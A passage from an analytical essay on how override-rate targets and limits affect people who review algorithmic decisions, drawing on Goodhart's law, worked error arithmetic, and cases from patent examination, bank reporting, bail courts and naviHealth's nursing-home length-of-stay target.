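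A third group could earn an extra 6p, but only on images where the AI's confidence was low, and the group's accuracy was 65.3%. Holstein and colleagues report that both changes in accuracy were statistically significant after weighting the participants. But the changes were only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is very weak evidence with 60 people in each group. The fall in reliance was much larger and more convincing. This fits the theory, which predicts that rewarding people for disagreeing with, or bypassing, a machine changes their behaviour more than their accuracy.

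### Four ways an override rate can mislead

The multitask model is about how people divide their effort. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) instead distinguishes four mechanisms that make a measure diverge from the goal behind it. Only one of them requires someone whose aims differ from the manager's.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure reflects luck as well as merit. An agency that treats high override rates as a sign of careful reading, and promotes the reviewers who have them, will promote some who read carefully and others who happened to get files on which the system did badly. If care and luck each explain half the variance between reviewers, then on a simple statistical model about two points of a reviewer's four-point lead over the average come from care. That reviewer is still likely to be more careful than a colleague picked at random.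 *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that this advantage can disappear when extreme luck is more common than extreme merit. For example, if a software fault sends a few reviewers hundreds of corrupted files, they will have the highest override rates however carelessly they read.

The extremal variant arises when a manager pushes a figure outside the range in which it was informative. Suppose reviewers who override 4% of cases are generally more careful than those who override 1%, and a manager concludes that 15% would be better still. If the system makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, 150 overrides can correct at most those 40 and must introduce at least 110 new ones. Any override rate above 8%, twice the system's error rate, must leave more errors than no review at all.

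In causal Goodhart, the manager's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and what it is meant to track. For example, each override might once have required a paragraph of reasons, which a reviewer could hardly write without reading the file. To encourage disagreement, the manager replaces the paragraph with a single click. Overrides go up, but each one is now weaker evidence that someone has read the file, even if every reviewer is honest.

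In adversarial Goodhart, the familiar kind, people manipulate the figure for their own ends. A reviewer who is short of her minimum might change an approval from 12 physiotherapy sessions to 11, or an insurer that must show a regulator many overrides might leave some obvious mistakes in its software for reviewers to correct. Manheim and Garrabrant call this response to incentives a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

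These mechanisms need different remedies. Using the override rate as a diagnostic gives reviewers much less reason to manipulate it, but the supervisor will still needlessly check the files of some reviewers whose rates are unusual only by chance. Punishing dishonest reviewers doesn't correct a 15% target or a badly designed form.

### Why results collect at a threshold

Most of the targets that managers set for reviewers are thresholds, so a reviewer's incentive also depends on how close they are to the target. If reviewers get a £200 monthly bonus for making at least 50 overrides in 1,000 cases, a reviewer with 47 on the last day gains £200 by finding three more. A colleague who already has 50 gains nothing from another override and may save a doubtful case for next month. Someone with 20 may give up. Holmström describes salespeople with monthly targets shifting sales between months in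 this way.

The theory therefore predicts unusually few reviewers just below 50 and unusually many at 50 or slightly above. If override rates are capped, reviewers should cluster just under the cap. If each review must last at least ten minutes, many files should close soon after the tenth minute, much as drug approvals cluster before regulators' deadlines.

A cluster is good evidence that people are responding to the number, but it doesn't show whether their decisions got worse. The reviewer with 47 may go back to three files that bothered her and correct a real mistake in each.

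Paying £4 for each override would remove the jump in pay at 50 overrides, and Holmström recommends such linear schemes where thresholds encourage people to manipulate timing. But paying per override would also give a reviewer a reason to reverse every decision she sees.

### When rewards do less harm

The recommendation to pay a fixed wage depends on people doing some of the work without a reward, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume they will because they enjoy it up to a point. Professional pride can also motivate a clinician to check, and it limits how much a reward for other work reduces that checking. In the eight-hour example, if the reviewer cares nine times as much about checking as about the counted activity, a reward of 2 cuts her checking from 7.2 hours to 6, a fall of a sixth instead of a third. But a reviewer who would rubber-stamp every file on a salary does no checking that a bonus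 could reduce, and removing her targets won't make her start.

If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, a stronger reward for the first also encourages the second. This effect depends on the tasks being easier for the worker to do together, not just more valuable to the employer together. Rewarding reviewers for giving specific reasons might work this way, since a clinician who has to cite a page of the notes has already done part of the reading. Rewarding her for writing longer reasons probably wouldn't have the same effect.

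Finally, a measure can be close to what the employer wants, and targets have improved the work in some institutions. Holmström uses the American bank Wells Fargo as an example of a measure that wasn't close. The bank set its branch managers aggressive sales goals, and some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A plain override count isn't close to what the employer wants either. The net score 2c − n is closer, so an employer could safely attach a stronger reward to it, provided that checkers reread enough files to keep luck from determining who gets paid.

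## Whether a minimum override rate produces real corrections

A minimum override rate improves decisions only if most of the overrides it adds are correct. There seems to be no published case of an organisation setting such a minimum for people reviewing an algorithm and measuring the result, so arguments for or against one rely on analogy. The closest evidence is an experiment in which workers disagreed with an AI to impress an evaluator. Patent examiners and banks have also been under pressure to object more often, though they were not reviewing an algorithm.

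### Which decisions a reviewer adds

A reviewer who is below the minimum override rate has already reversed the decisions she thought were wrong, so to reach it she has to reverse decisions she would otherwise have let stand.

For a reviewer who needs more overrides to meet the minimum, borderline cases are an obvious choice because she can defend either answer. She may also pick cases where nobody will complain. If she approves an operation that the software refused, the patient and the surgeon are pleased, and the insurer will hardly notice the cost. At a bank, it may be safer to refuse a loan that the software approved, since the applicant need never learn of the approval. The added overrides may therefore be mostly approvals or mostly refusals, depending on who is likely to object.

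When a reviewer overrides decisions only to meet the minimum, most of those overrides will be mistakes by her own judgment, even the borderline ones. If wrongly accepting a decision were as bad as wrongly overriding it, she would have overridden any decision she thought more likely wrong than right without a minimum.

### A 10% minimum in the earlier example

The careful reviewer in the earlier example overrides 50 of 1,000 decisions, 30 of them correctly. This leaves 30 errors, of which she missed 10 and introduced 20. If her employer sets a 10% minimum, she must override another 50 of the remaining 950 decisions, which contain the 10 errors she missed. If she picks them at random, she corrects about 0.5 errors and introduces about 49.5. About 79 errors then remain, compared with 40 if nobody had reviewed the decisions.

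She would probably do better than chance, but even a perfect choice doesn't rescue the target:

| How she chooses the extra 50 | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra overrides | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| At random (on average) | 0.5 | 49.5 | 79 |
| Ten times as well as chance | 5 | 45 | 70 |
| Finds every remaining error | 10 | 40 | 60 |

A minimum closer to the system's 4% error rate also does damage. At 6%, the reviewer needs only ten more overrides, but if she picks them at random, nearly 40 errors remain, almost as many as without her review. The damage grows as the software improves. If a new version makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions instead of 40, a 10% minimum leaves at least 90 errors. A regulator that sets one minimum for many institutions would need to know each system's error rate, and would then have less need of the override rate.

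The best case for a minimum is a reviewer who has been approving everything unread. If a 5% minimum makes him start reading and he becomes as good as the careful reviewer, his errors fall from 40 to 30. If he instead reverses 50 decisions at random, they rise to 86. Since reading removes 10 errors and random reversal adds 46, a 5% minimum reduces the total number of errors among such reviewers only if more than about 82% of them respond by reading.

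Reviewers can meet a minimum override rate more quickly by reversing decisions without reading the files. A reversal takes seconds, while reading a file may take a quarter of an hour. A minimum might well make reviewers more attentive if they also have to give specific reasons for their overrides, or if a colleague rereads some of them, though those checks may account for most of the improvement.

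Even with a 5% minimum, the careful reviewer will sometimes have to invent overrides. She averages 50 a month, but in some months the software will make fewer mistakes and she will find only 42, eight short of the minimum.

### Workers who wanted to look independent

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 American freelancers to each sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "truck". Workers made a first choice and then saw an AI's answer. If the two differed, they could keep their own or switch. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A human resources specialist would score each worker, and workers expected a good score to improve their chances of a second job at twice the pay.

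In the control group, the specialist saw only how many final answers were correct. In the other groups, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Nobody set a minimum for disagreement. All the workers knew that the specialist was told to judge only who would be most accurate at the same task, with the same AI.

Workers still switched to the AI's answer less often when she could see it, on 26.2% of images compared with 30.5% in the control group. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

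To test whether the workers under observation had chosen those rejections well, Almog simulated random ones by undoing 14% of the switches in the control group's results. This reduced the accuracy gain from the AI's advice from 23.8 to 20.4 percentage points. The observed workers gained 20.3 points, so their extra overrides were about as good as random ones. They also spent about two seconds longer on each first choice, but those choices were no more accurate.

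Telling the workers that the specialist already knew they had good track records made no difference. Their fear had some basis. When Almog later asked returning workers to score one another, with pay that depended on a partner's accuracy, they marked colleagues down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a colleague's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found the effect even when being observed had no financial consequences. Use of the AI fell by 4.5 points and accuracy by 2.7.

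This experiment is the closest to direct evidence on minimum override rates, and it suggests that a manager can create an informal minimum by looking at the agreement rate. But the task was unusually unfavourable to overrides. No worker alone was as accurate as the AI, and the control group, at 79.1%, did worse than if it had accepted every answer, so workers were overriding too much even when nobody was monitoring them. A clinician who has a letter that the software was not given is better placed to correct it, and if she has been overriding too little, some pressure to disagree could improve her decisions.

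### The Patent Office's second pair of eyes

Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) decide whether an invention deserves a patent. In the early 2000s, the office began to have a second examiner check business-method applications before it allowed them. These applications cover ways of doing business and had attracted a lot of criticism. The office extended this "second pair of eyes" review to all technologies in May 2005. One of the main reasons, according to its account in *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice* (Inventors Digest), was that 5.3% of allowances in the 2004 fiscal year contained errors.

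The review covered allowances, so a colleague was more likely to find an examiner's mistake if the examiner had wrongly allowed an application than if they had wrongly rejected it. The equivalent for automated decisions would be a manager who rereads the cases in which a reviewer agreed with the software but never those in which the reviewer overrode it.

Allowances fell steeply. USPTO's *Quality updates and initiatives* (2009) gives the share of completed applications that ended in an allowance, along with the error rate among allowances:

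| Fiscal year | Applications allowed | Allowances with an error |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 62.5% | 5.3% |
| 2005 | 58.7% | 4.6% |
| 2006 | 53.6% | 3.5% |
| 2007 | 50.9% | 3.5% |
| 2008 | 43.2% | 3.7% |
| 2009 | 40.6% | 3.1% |

From 1975 to 2004, the allowance rate was never below 61%. Under the programme, the office's own measure of quality improved, with errors among allowances falling by about two-fifths, but that measure leaves out good applications that examiners rejected.

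Of every 100 completed applications in 2004, examiners allowed 62.5, about 3.3 of them wrongly. In 2009 they allowed 40.6, about 1.3 of them wrongly. That is about two fewer wrong allowances per 100 applications, but 22 fewer allowances altogether. If the applications had been equally good in both years and the standard had stayed the same, about 20 of those 22 would have been sound inventions that no longer got a patent. Probably neither condition held exactly, so 20 is nearer an upper limit than an estimate.

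Many patent lawyers thought examiners were rejecting applications to stay out of trouble. Itinerant Patent Attorney's *New PTO Director Must Change the Agency’s Culture* (2009), a blog post, describes penalties for allowing marginal applications and a "culture of fear". *Comments on Enhancement in the Quality of Patents* (2010), a submission to the patent office, argues that the office concentrated on the quality of allowances and largely ignored that of rejections. The lawyers had clients who wanted patents, so they were not neutral. One of them conceded in the comments under IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners Told To Issue Patents* (2009) that the office did review rejections, though in his view less often than allowances.

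Some of these figures have other possible explanations. The allowance rate had already fallen from 70.9% in 2000 to 62.5% in 2004, before the review covered all technologies, although it fell about twice as fast afterwards. Itinerant Patent Attorney's *Director Kappos to patent examiners* (2009) attributes part of the rise in rejections to recent court decisions. IPBiz's *USPTO examiners told to allow more cases?* (2009) attributes the rise to politics, particularly a widely repeated claim, which it calls fanciful, that the office granted 97% of applications.

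Applicants also asked for more rounds of examination, which they can pay for after a final rejection. These requests grew from 13.0% of filings in 2004 to 29.9% in 2009. If the office counted each finished round as a completed application, the allowance rate would fall even when the invention eventually got its patent. This explanation partly overlaps with the lawyers' complaint, because nervous examiners would also have led applicants to ask for more rounds.

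The best evidence against the complaint comes from appeals. If examiners had been rejecting sound applications, the office's appeal board should have overturned more of their decisions, but the share it upheld at least in part rose from 62% in 2006 to 73% in 2009. However, the board never saw the cases of applicants who gave up, and it saw only the rejections that the office chose to defend. In 2009, when applicants filed an appeal brief, the office reopened the examination in 28.9% of cases and allowed the application in another 11.7%.

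Differences between units also make it hard to blame the second check alone. All business-method units were subject to it, but IPWatchdog's *Business Methods by the Numbers* (2012) found allowance rates ranging from 4.3% to 43% across these units. Local managers, or the kind of invention each unit handled, must have mattered a good deal.

In August 2009 the office's new director, David Kappos, told examiners in an e-mail that "patent quality does not equal rejection" (reproduced in Patently-O's *Director Kappos*, 2009). He wrote that good work sometimes meant rejecting every claim and sometimes meant granting broad ones. He called the pressure to reject "speculation", so he was not admitting that his predecessors had applied it. Techdirt's *Commerce Secretary, New USPTO Head Suggesting They Want More Patents, Approved Faster* (2009) predicted that the change in approach would make a bad patent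 system worse.

More checking does not have to push examiners towards either allowing or rejecting applications. Examiners seeking promotion to primary examiner go through a review of nearly two years, in which the office checks a large share of their written decisions and requires a low error rate. Patent Progress (2018) argues that this review improved their decisions, citing research by Blatt and Huang that compared examiners' allowance rates before, during and after it. The office's quality programme now reviews rejections as well as allowances, according to the Commerce Department OIG's audit *The United States Patent and Trademark Office Needs to Strengthen Its Patent* (2025). But *The Illusion of Quality at the USPTO*, a practitioner's article on Mondaq, complains that the office reopens a wrongly allowed application but leaves a wrongly rejected one as it is.

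The patent figures show how an organisation can reduce the errors it counts while possibly adding many uncounted ones. Judging a minimum override rate would require knowing how many of the extra rejections were wrong, which these figures can't show.

### Banks that report too much

Since 1996, American banks have had to send the government a suspicious activity report whenever they think a customer may be laundering money. A bank can face a large fine for missing a case, such as the $50 million AmSouth Bank paid, but no fine for reporting an innocent customer, even though the mistake may be embarrassing. Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, was once reported by mistake.

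*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models how banks decide which transactions to report as possible money laundering. A bank can monitor a transaction and learn whether it looks suspicious, but the signal is sometimes wrong. The government sees only whether the bank has filed a report, and it uses the reports to decide which transactions to investigate. If it proves laundering in a transaction that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

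Let β be the probability that a transaction is laundering, given what the bank knows, I the probability that the government uncovers laundering without a report, F the fine and c the cost of filing. The bank files whenever

βIF > c.

In an invented example, 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A suspicious-looking transaction has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, and an ordinary-looking one has about a 0.11% chance. If a report costs $50 and the government uncovers one unreported case in ten, the bank reports suspicious-looking transactions once the fine exceeds $6,000, though the fine must be somewhat larger to make monitoring worthwhile too. Once the fine exceeds about $446,000, the bank also reports ordinary-looking transactions.

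Below that second threshold, a bank with 10,000 transactions files 1,080 reports on average, and 90 of them, or one in 12, concern real laundering. Investigators can use these reports to narrow their search. Above the threshold, the bank reports all 10,000 transactions, and only one in 100 involves laundering. The reports then no longer help investigators decide which transactions to examine, a problem Takáts calls "crying wolf".

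In the model, prosecutions first rise as fines increase, because banks start to monitor their customers, then fall when fines become excessive. A minimum override rate may work similarly. A low minimum might get an idle reviewer to read the cases, but a high one makes a careful reviewer override some decisions at random. In the example of the 10% minimum, these random overrides cut her override precision from 60% to about 30%. If a supervisor has to confirm her overrides, the supervisor has good reason to take each one less seriously. If the overrides take effect at once, the added mistakes directly affect the people concerned, a harm that Takáts's model of reports does not include.

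Takáts proposes lower fines or a fee for each report, so that a bank bears some of the cost of needless reports. For reviewers, the closest equivalent is to deduct mistaken overrides from their scores, as the net score 2c − n does. Without such a deduction, a minimum penalises reviewers only for overriding too few decisions.

American data from the period are consistent with the model. Fines by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the agency that receives the reports, grew from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Banks and other deposit-takers increased their filings by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN worried that banks had decided to "file more reports, regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

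National totals like these can't isolate the effect of fines, especially since the attacks of September 11, 2001 changed what banks looked for and how prosecutors spent their time. Takáts calls the evidence scattered. A comparison between countries points the same way. Unger and van Waarden, whose work Brookings' *What the FinCEN leaks reveal about the ongoing war on dirty money* summarises, found that Dutch banks filed fewer reports in the late 2000s while American filings soared. Conviction rates rose in the Netherlands and stayed roughly flat in the United States. RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* cites an analysis of the European Union in which each additional report contributed less to convictions as volumes grew. That is weaker support than it may seem, since an additional report can contribute less than earlier ones and still be worth having.

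The best-designed study, *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), had more encouraging results. It compared Italian banks that regulators inspected in 2012 and 2013 with banks that they did not. After an inspection, banks filed more reports, of both high and low quality, than they otherwise would have. The increase came mainly from banks against which the regulators took some action, ranging from a letter of reprimand to a fine.

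Gara and colleagues treat this as evidence against crying wolf in Italy. It is consistent with the model, in which moderate pressure also produces useful reports, but it counts against assuming that people under pressure to object will only add noise. The kind of pressure may also have mattered. When Italian inspectors found a suspicious transaction that a bank had not reported, they asked the bank to explain why. A manager could likewise reread some of a reviewer's approvals and ask about any errors the reviewer missed. The reviewer would then have a reason to look for real mistakes without having to meet an override target.

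## Whether a limit on overrides removes errors or suppresses dissent

A maximum override rate makes sense if reviewers disagree with the system too often and are mostly wrong when they do. Managers who believe this can cap overrides, judge staff by how closely they follow the system, or make each override more trouble to record. Studies of American bail judges support this view. But when a health insurer judged its staff by how closely they followed an algorithm, some said this stopped them from speaking up for patients.

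### Bail judges who overrode an algorithm

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see an algorithm's recommendation and may override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) used records from one American city, starting in October 2016, to examine whether these overrides made decisions more accurate.

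Nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released, so the study uses quasi-experimental methods, which rely on differences that arose largely by chance. When chance decides which judge hears a case, strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can then use the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges to estimate how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

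Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most chose their overrides no better than at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These shares are the same in the 2023 working paper and the 2025 version in the *Review of Economic Studies*.

There were only 62 judges, so the successful group is about six people. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, calls the evidence about what set them apart suggestive. The successful judges were much less likely to release defendants with violent charges against an adult or with aggravating conditions. When researchers gave a statistical model this information, it predicted the successful judges' decisions more accurately and the other judges' less accurately. Angelova and colleagues also suggest that the successful judges were less likely to overreact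 to striking events.

A single limit for all 62 judges would prevent many poor overrides, but it would also restrict the six who improve on the algorithm. It would suit the rest poorly too, because the best limit for a judge whose overrides are no better than random is zero. A court that knew who the six were could let them override freely, but identifying them requires outcome data that an insurer or a benefits office often lacks.

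A limit on overrides may reduce bias in human decisions, but it can also preserve faults in the recommendations. Kentucky introduced a risk tool as a bail reform, but it did not increase releases overall. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites research that found Kentucky judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. A limit on those overrides might have reduced the disparity. But *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), which analyses the first randomised trial of a widely used pretrial tool, suggests from preliminary data that the tool's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. If they are, limiting overrides would keep people in jail needlessly.

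### A 2% maximum in the earlier example

The careful reviewer in the earlier example overrides 50 of 1,000 decisions, 30 of them correctly, which leaves 30 errors. Suppose her employer limits her to 20 overrides. If she keeps the 20 she is surest of and 18 of those are right, 24 errors remain, so the limit has helped. If she can't tell her good overrides from her bad ones, about 12 of the 20 will be right and 36 errors will remain.

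The last column of the table accounts for some errors being worse than others. It assumes that all 40 of the system's errors are wrong refusals and, as before, that a wrong refusal does four times as much harm as a wrong approval.

| | Overrides | Correct overrides | Errors at the end | Harm at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Review without a limit | 50 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
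| 2% limit, good ranking | 20 | 18 | 24 | 90 |
| 2% limit, break-even | 20 | 15 | 30 | 105 |
| 2% limit, no ranking | 20 | 12 | 36 | 120 |

The limit reduces the number of errors only if more than 15 of the 20 remaining overrides are right, which means fewer than half of the 30 it prevents would have been correct. Even with good ranking, the harm rises from 60 to 90, because the limit avoids 18 wrong approvals but also prevents 12 corrections of wrong refusals.

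A limit on overrides helps when a reviewer overestimates her chances of being right but still knows which of her doubts are weakest. This is quite possible, since people can be overconfident and still have some idea of what they are least sure about. But if she judges her chances accurately and treats all errors as equally bad, she overrides only when she is more likely right than wrong, so the overrides that the limit prevents would, on average, have been improvements.

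In practice, she would also have to choose before she has seen all the cases. Files arrive over a month, and on the fifth day she can't know whether a stronger case for an override will come on the twenty-fifth. She may save overrides that she never uses, or run out and have to approve a decision she is sure is wrong.

The limit does the most damage when the system starts making more errors. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) lists data errors and unusual facts as reasons to let people override an algorithm. If a fault in the data raises the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 100, a reviewer with 20 overrides must leave at least 80 in place. Her override rate will still be 2%, so a manager who watches that figure won't notice the change.

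### naviHealth's target for nursing-home stays

An employer can limit disagreement without counting overrides. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages rehabilitation for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with a database of six million earlier patients.

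A case manager, typically a nurse or therapist, runs the software, collects the medical records and decides whether to press for more care. The company's physicians make any decision to stop paying.

Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents that set targets for these case managers. In 2022, the case managers had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the length nH Predict estimated. In 2023, naviHealth narrowed this to less than 1%.

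naviHealth calculated the difference across all of a case manager's patients. If the software estimated 100 days for ten patients together, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. One case manager had 27 patients on her or his list, and the software gave one of them 17 days. If all 27 had the same estimate, the 1% target would have allowed about four and a half extra days for the whole group, or roughly four hours each.

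Some patients needed far more than that. In testimony to a Senate investigation, an association of nursing homes described a patient with an estimated stay of 13.2 days who had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. To offset those 16 days and meet the target, a case manager would have needed about 94 patients with 17-day estimates who all left exactly on time, or other patients who left early. The 2023 target also included "short stays", such as those of patients who soon went back to hospital. Going back to hospital is not a sign of good care, but a patient who did so after three days of an estimated 17 would presumably have freed 14 days for the others.

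Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said the company fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Lynch said supervisors also told her that too many of her patients were appealing.

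UnitedHealth rejected as false the claim that naviHealth encourages employees to use the tool to deny care. It said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and that medical directors base refusals on Medicare's criteria. A spokesperson acknowledged the 1% target but described it as one of several measures. The spokesperson said supervisors would look into why a case manager missed the target and would not judge her on that figure alone.

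If supervisors only looked into the reasons when a case manager missed the target, naviHealth was using it much like a diagnostic measure. But the company listed it among a case manager's performance goals, and staff believed their jobs depended on it. Ross and Herman interviewed only three former case managers about the target, two of them anonymously, so it is unclear how often naviHealth punished anyone for missing it. The documentary evidence that the target existed is stronger than the interview evidence of how strictly managers enforced it.

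### Whether the extra days were errors

Supporters of the target can point out that nursing homes have long had a financial reason to keep patients longer than necessary, and that many patients would rather be at home. Some requests for longer stays were surely mistaken. In a 2022 paper, a senior executive and co-authors from UnitedHealth's Optum division reported that naviHealth saved an average of more than 20% per episode of care. But an insurer saves money when it stops paying for necessary days as well as unnecessary ones, so the savings don't prove that the days were unnecessary.

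A stay longer than the estimate isn't necessarily an error. nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will stay from the records of similar patients, while coverage under Medicare's rules depends on whether the individual patient needs skilled care every day. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told Ross and Herman that length of stay also depends on family support and on what people can afford. Even if the forecast is right on average, some patients will need to stay longer than it predicts.

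Since January 2024, Medicare has required insurers to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. An insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end payment based on the prediction alone. These rules are hard to reconcile with a target that leaves about four hours per patient for individual circumstances.

*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), filed by patients and families suing UnitedHealth, cites a Senate report on the company's denials of claims for care after a hospital stay. According to the report, the denial rate rose from 8.7% in 2019, when naviHealth began working for the company, to 22.7% in 2022. The documented targets date from 2022 and 2023, so they can't explain the whole rise.

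Insurers reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth had processed, according to a federal finding reported in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (HEALTH CARE un-covered, 2026) by Wendell Potter, a critic of the insurance industry. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be much lower. Even so, 97% is very high for a company whose managers were trying to reduce disagreement with its software.

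### The case against UnitedHealth

UnitedHealth's main defence is that physicians make the decision to refuse care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, whom STAT calls case managers, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare covers a stay, she refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who decide without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the software to help choose when to review a patient's progress.

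Even if all of this is true, the target could still increase refusals. A coordinator can approve another week without involving a physician. If approving it would make her miss the target, she has a reason to refer the case instead to a physician, who never sees nH Predict's estimate and may refuse the week. The physician would be a safeguard if he read the file carefully. In 2021, staff complained that one physician was refusing further care for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to Ross and Herman, a supervisor told them that he "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager said that naviHealth trains its physicians to read every document and that the company was unaware of these complaints.

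naviHealth also restricted which cases its staff could approve. Until November 2023, employees who screened requests for rehabilitation had to send most requests from permanent nursing-home residents to a physician. Current and former employees said the physicians usually refused them, which the company disputed. Its explanation was that these were complex cases, and that an internal review had since found that the employees could handle more of them. A rule like this prevents overrides by removing the authority to make them, so no override rate would reveal it.

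The families of two patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and other patients and families have since joined. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians and disciplined employees who departed from the algorithm's recommendations. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He let two contract claims continue, which depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

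In its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce records that could show how managers used the target. The records cover the evaluation, pay and discipline of its coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. The judge refused to order the same for every naviHealth employee. If the company often disciplined coordinators over their length-of-stay figures, these records should show it.

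No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. In May 2026, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and required the case to be ready for trial by about December 6, 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings includes several later scheduling orders, the latest from September 18, 2026, so these dates may have changed. Humana, another naviHealth client, faces a similar suit, and Cigna faces one over how fast its doctors refused claims.

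### Officers who change the score

Probation and juvenile detention agencies have used override limits for much longer. An officer fills in a form about a person's record, work, family and attitudes, and the tool adds up the answers and assigns a risk level. Guidance for these tools commonly recommends that officers override only a small share of the results, usually between 5% and 20%. If they override more often, the agency should find out whether the tool or the staff are at fault.

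The case for limiting overrides is similar to the case for limiting judges' discretion. Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo (2012) studied offenders in Ontario and found that professionals' overrides made a risk assessment tool worse at predicting who would reoffend. Agencies also want people with similar records to receive similar treatment, and frequent overrides undermine that.

But an officer who disagrees with the result can change her answers instead of overriding it. *Negotiated Risk* (Hannah-Moffat, Maurutto and Turnbull, 2009) describes Canadian probation officers who adjusted their answers until the tool gave the score they wanted. Suppose an officer thinks that a man with a "medium" score is dangerous. Questions about his attitude or his friends leave room for judgment, so she can mark two of them more severely, get a "high" score, and accept the tool's recommendation without an override.

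An officer who does this may mean well, and her judgment may even be right. But the agency will count her decision as agreement and lose the chance to ask why she disagreed. It will also have a false record of the man's attitudes, which later officers may rely on. If the agency uses these records to test or update the tool, its designers will learn from answers that officers chose to get a particular result.

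A limit on overrides can therefore reduce the override rate without reducing disagreement. The agency could detect this by having a second officer score some of the same people independently, or by checking whether scores cluster just above the line between two risk levels. naviHealth's case managers could have influenced nH Predict's estimate in a similar way, because it depended partly on their answers to questions such as how much help a patient needed to reach the toilet. An agency can also change the recommendations themselves, as American immigration authorities did with their detention tool.

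### Written reasons as a price on disagreement

Even without a limit on overrides, a recommendation can make disagreement riskier for the person deciding. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a recommendation can point to it, while one who overrode it has to defend her own judgment.

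Many organisations also require a written reason for each override but none for agreement. A written reason lets a supervisor or a court see what the reviewer noticed. But when explaining an override would take five minutes and accepting the recommendation takes one second, the reviewer is tempted to accept.

The earlier rule for when to override weighed p, the chance that the system is wrong, against the harms a of a missed error and b of a mistaken override. If r is the trouble of writing a reason, in the same units as the harms, the reviewer overrides when

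p > (b + r) / (a + b).

Suppose the harm of accepting a wrong decision (a) is 4, the harm of overriding a correct one (b) is 1, and the effort of writing a justification (r) is 0.2. A reviewer who gives the harms their full weight will override once she thinks there is a 24% chance that the system is wrong, compared with 20% without the writing requirement, so the requirement discourages only weak doubts. But if a tired or indifferent colleague gives the harms a tenth of their weight, a becomes 0.4 and b becomes 0.1, while r stays at 0.2. He won't override until he thinks the chance of an error is above 60%.

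Requiring a written explanation for each override has one advantage over a fixed limit. If the system suddenly makes 100 errors instead of 40, a reviewer who is willing to write 100 explanations can correct all of them. Takáts's proposal to charge banks for each suspicious activity report works in much the same way.

When people have to give reasons very often, they may enter meaningless ones, as has happened in hospitals. Doctors override most of the warnings that prescribing software gives about allergies and possible drug interactions, often rightly, because many don't apply to the patient. Some systems require a reason before the doctor can continue. Researchers who have read the entries have found full stops, random letters and stock phrases that explain nothing. Once a doctor learns that the software will accept a full stop, she can meet the requirement with almost no effort and without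 giving the hospital an explanation.

A menu of reasons prevents blank entries, but a doctor in a hurry can choose the first item every time. A supervisor could discourage this by reading some of the reasons, though doctors may then avoid overrides that are hard to explain briefly. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is deteriorating before she can say exactly why. Requiring a precise reason will deter her from overriding more than it deters a colleague who has a weaker concern but can cite a laboratory result.

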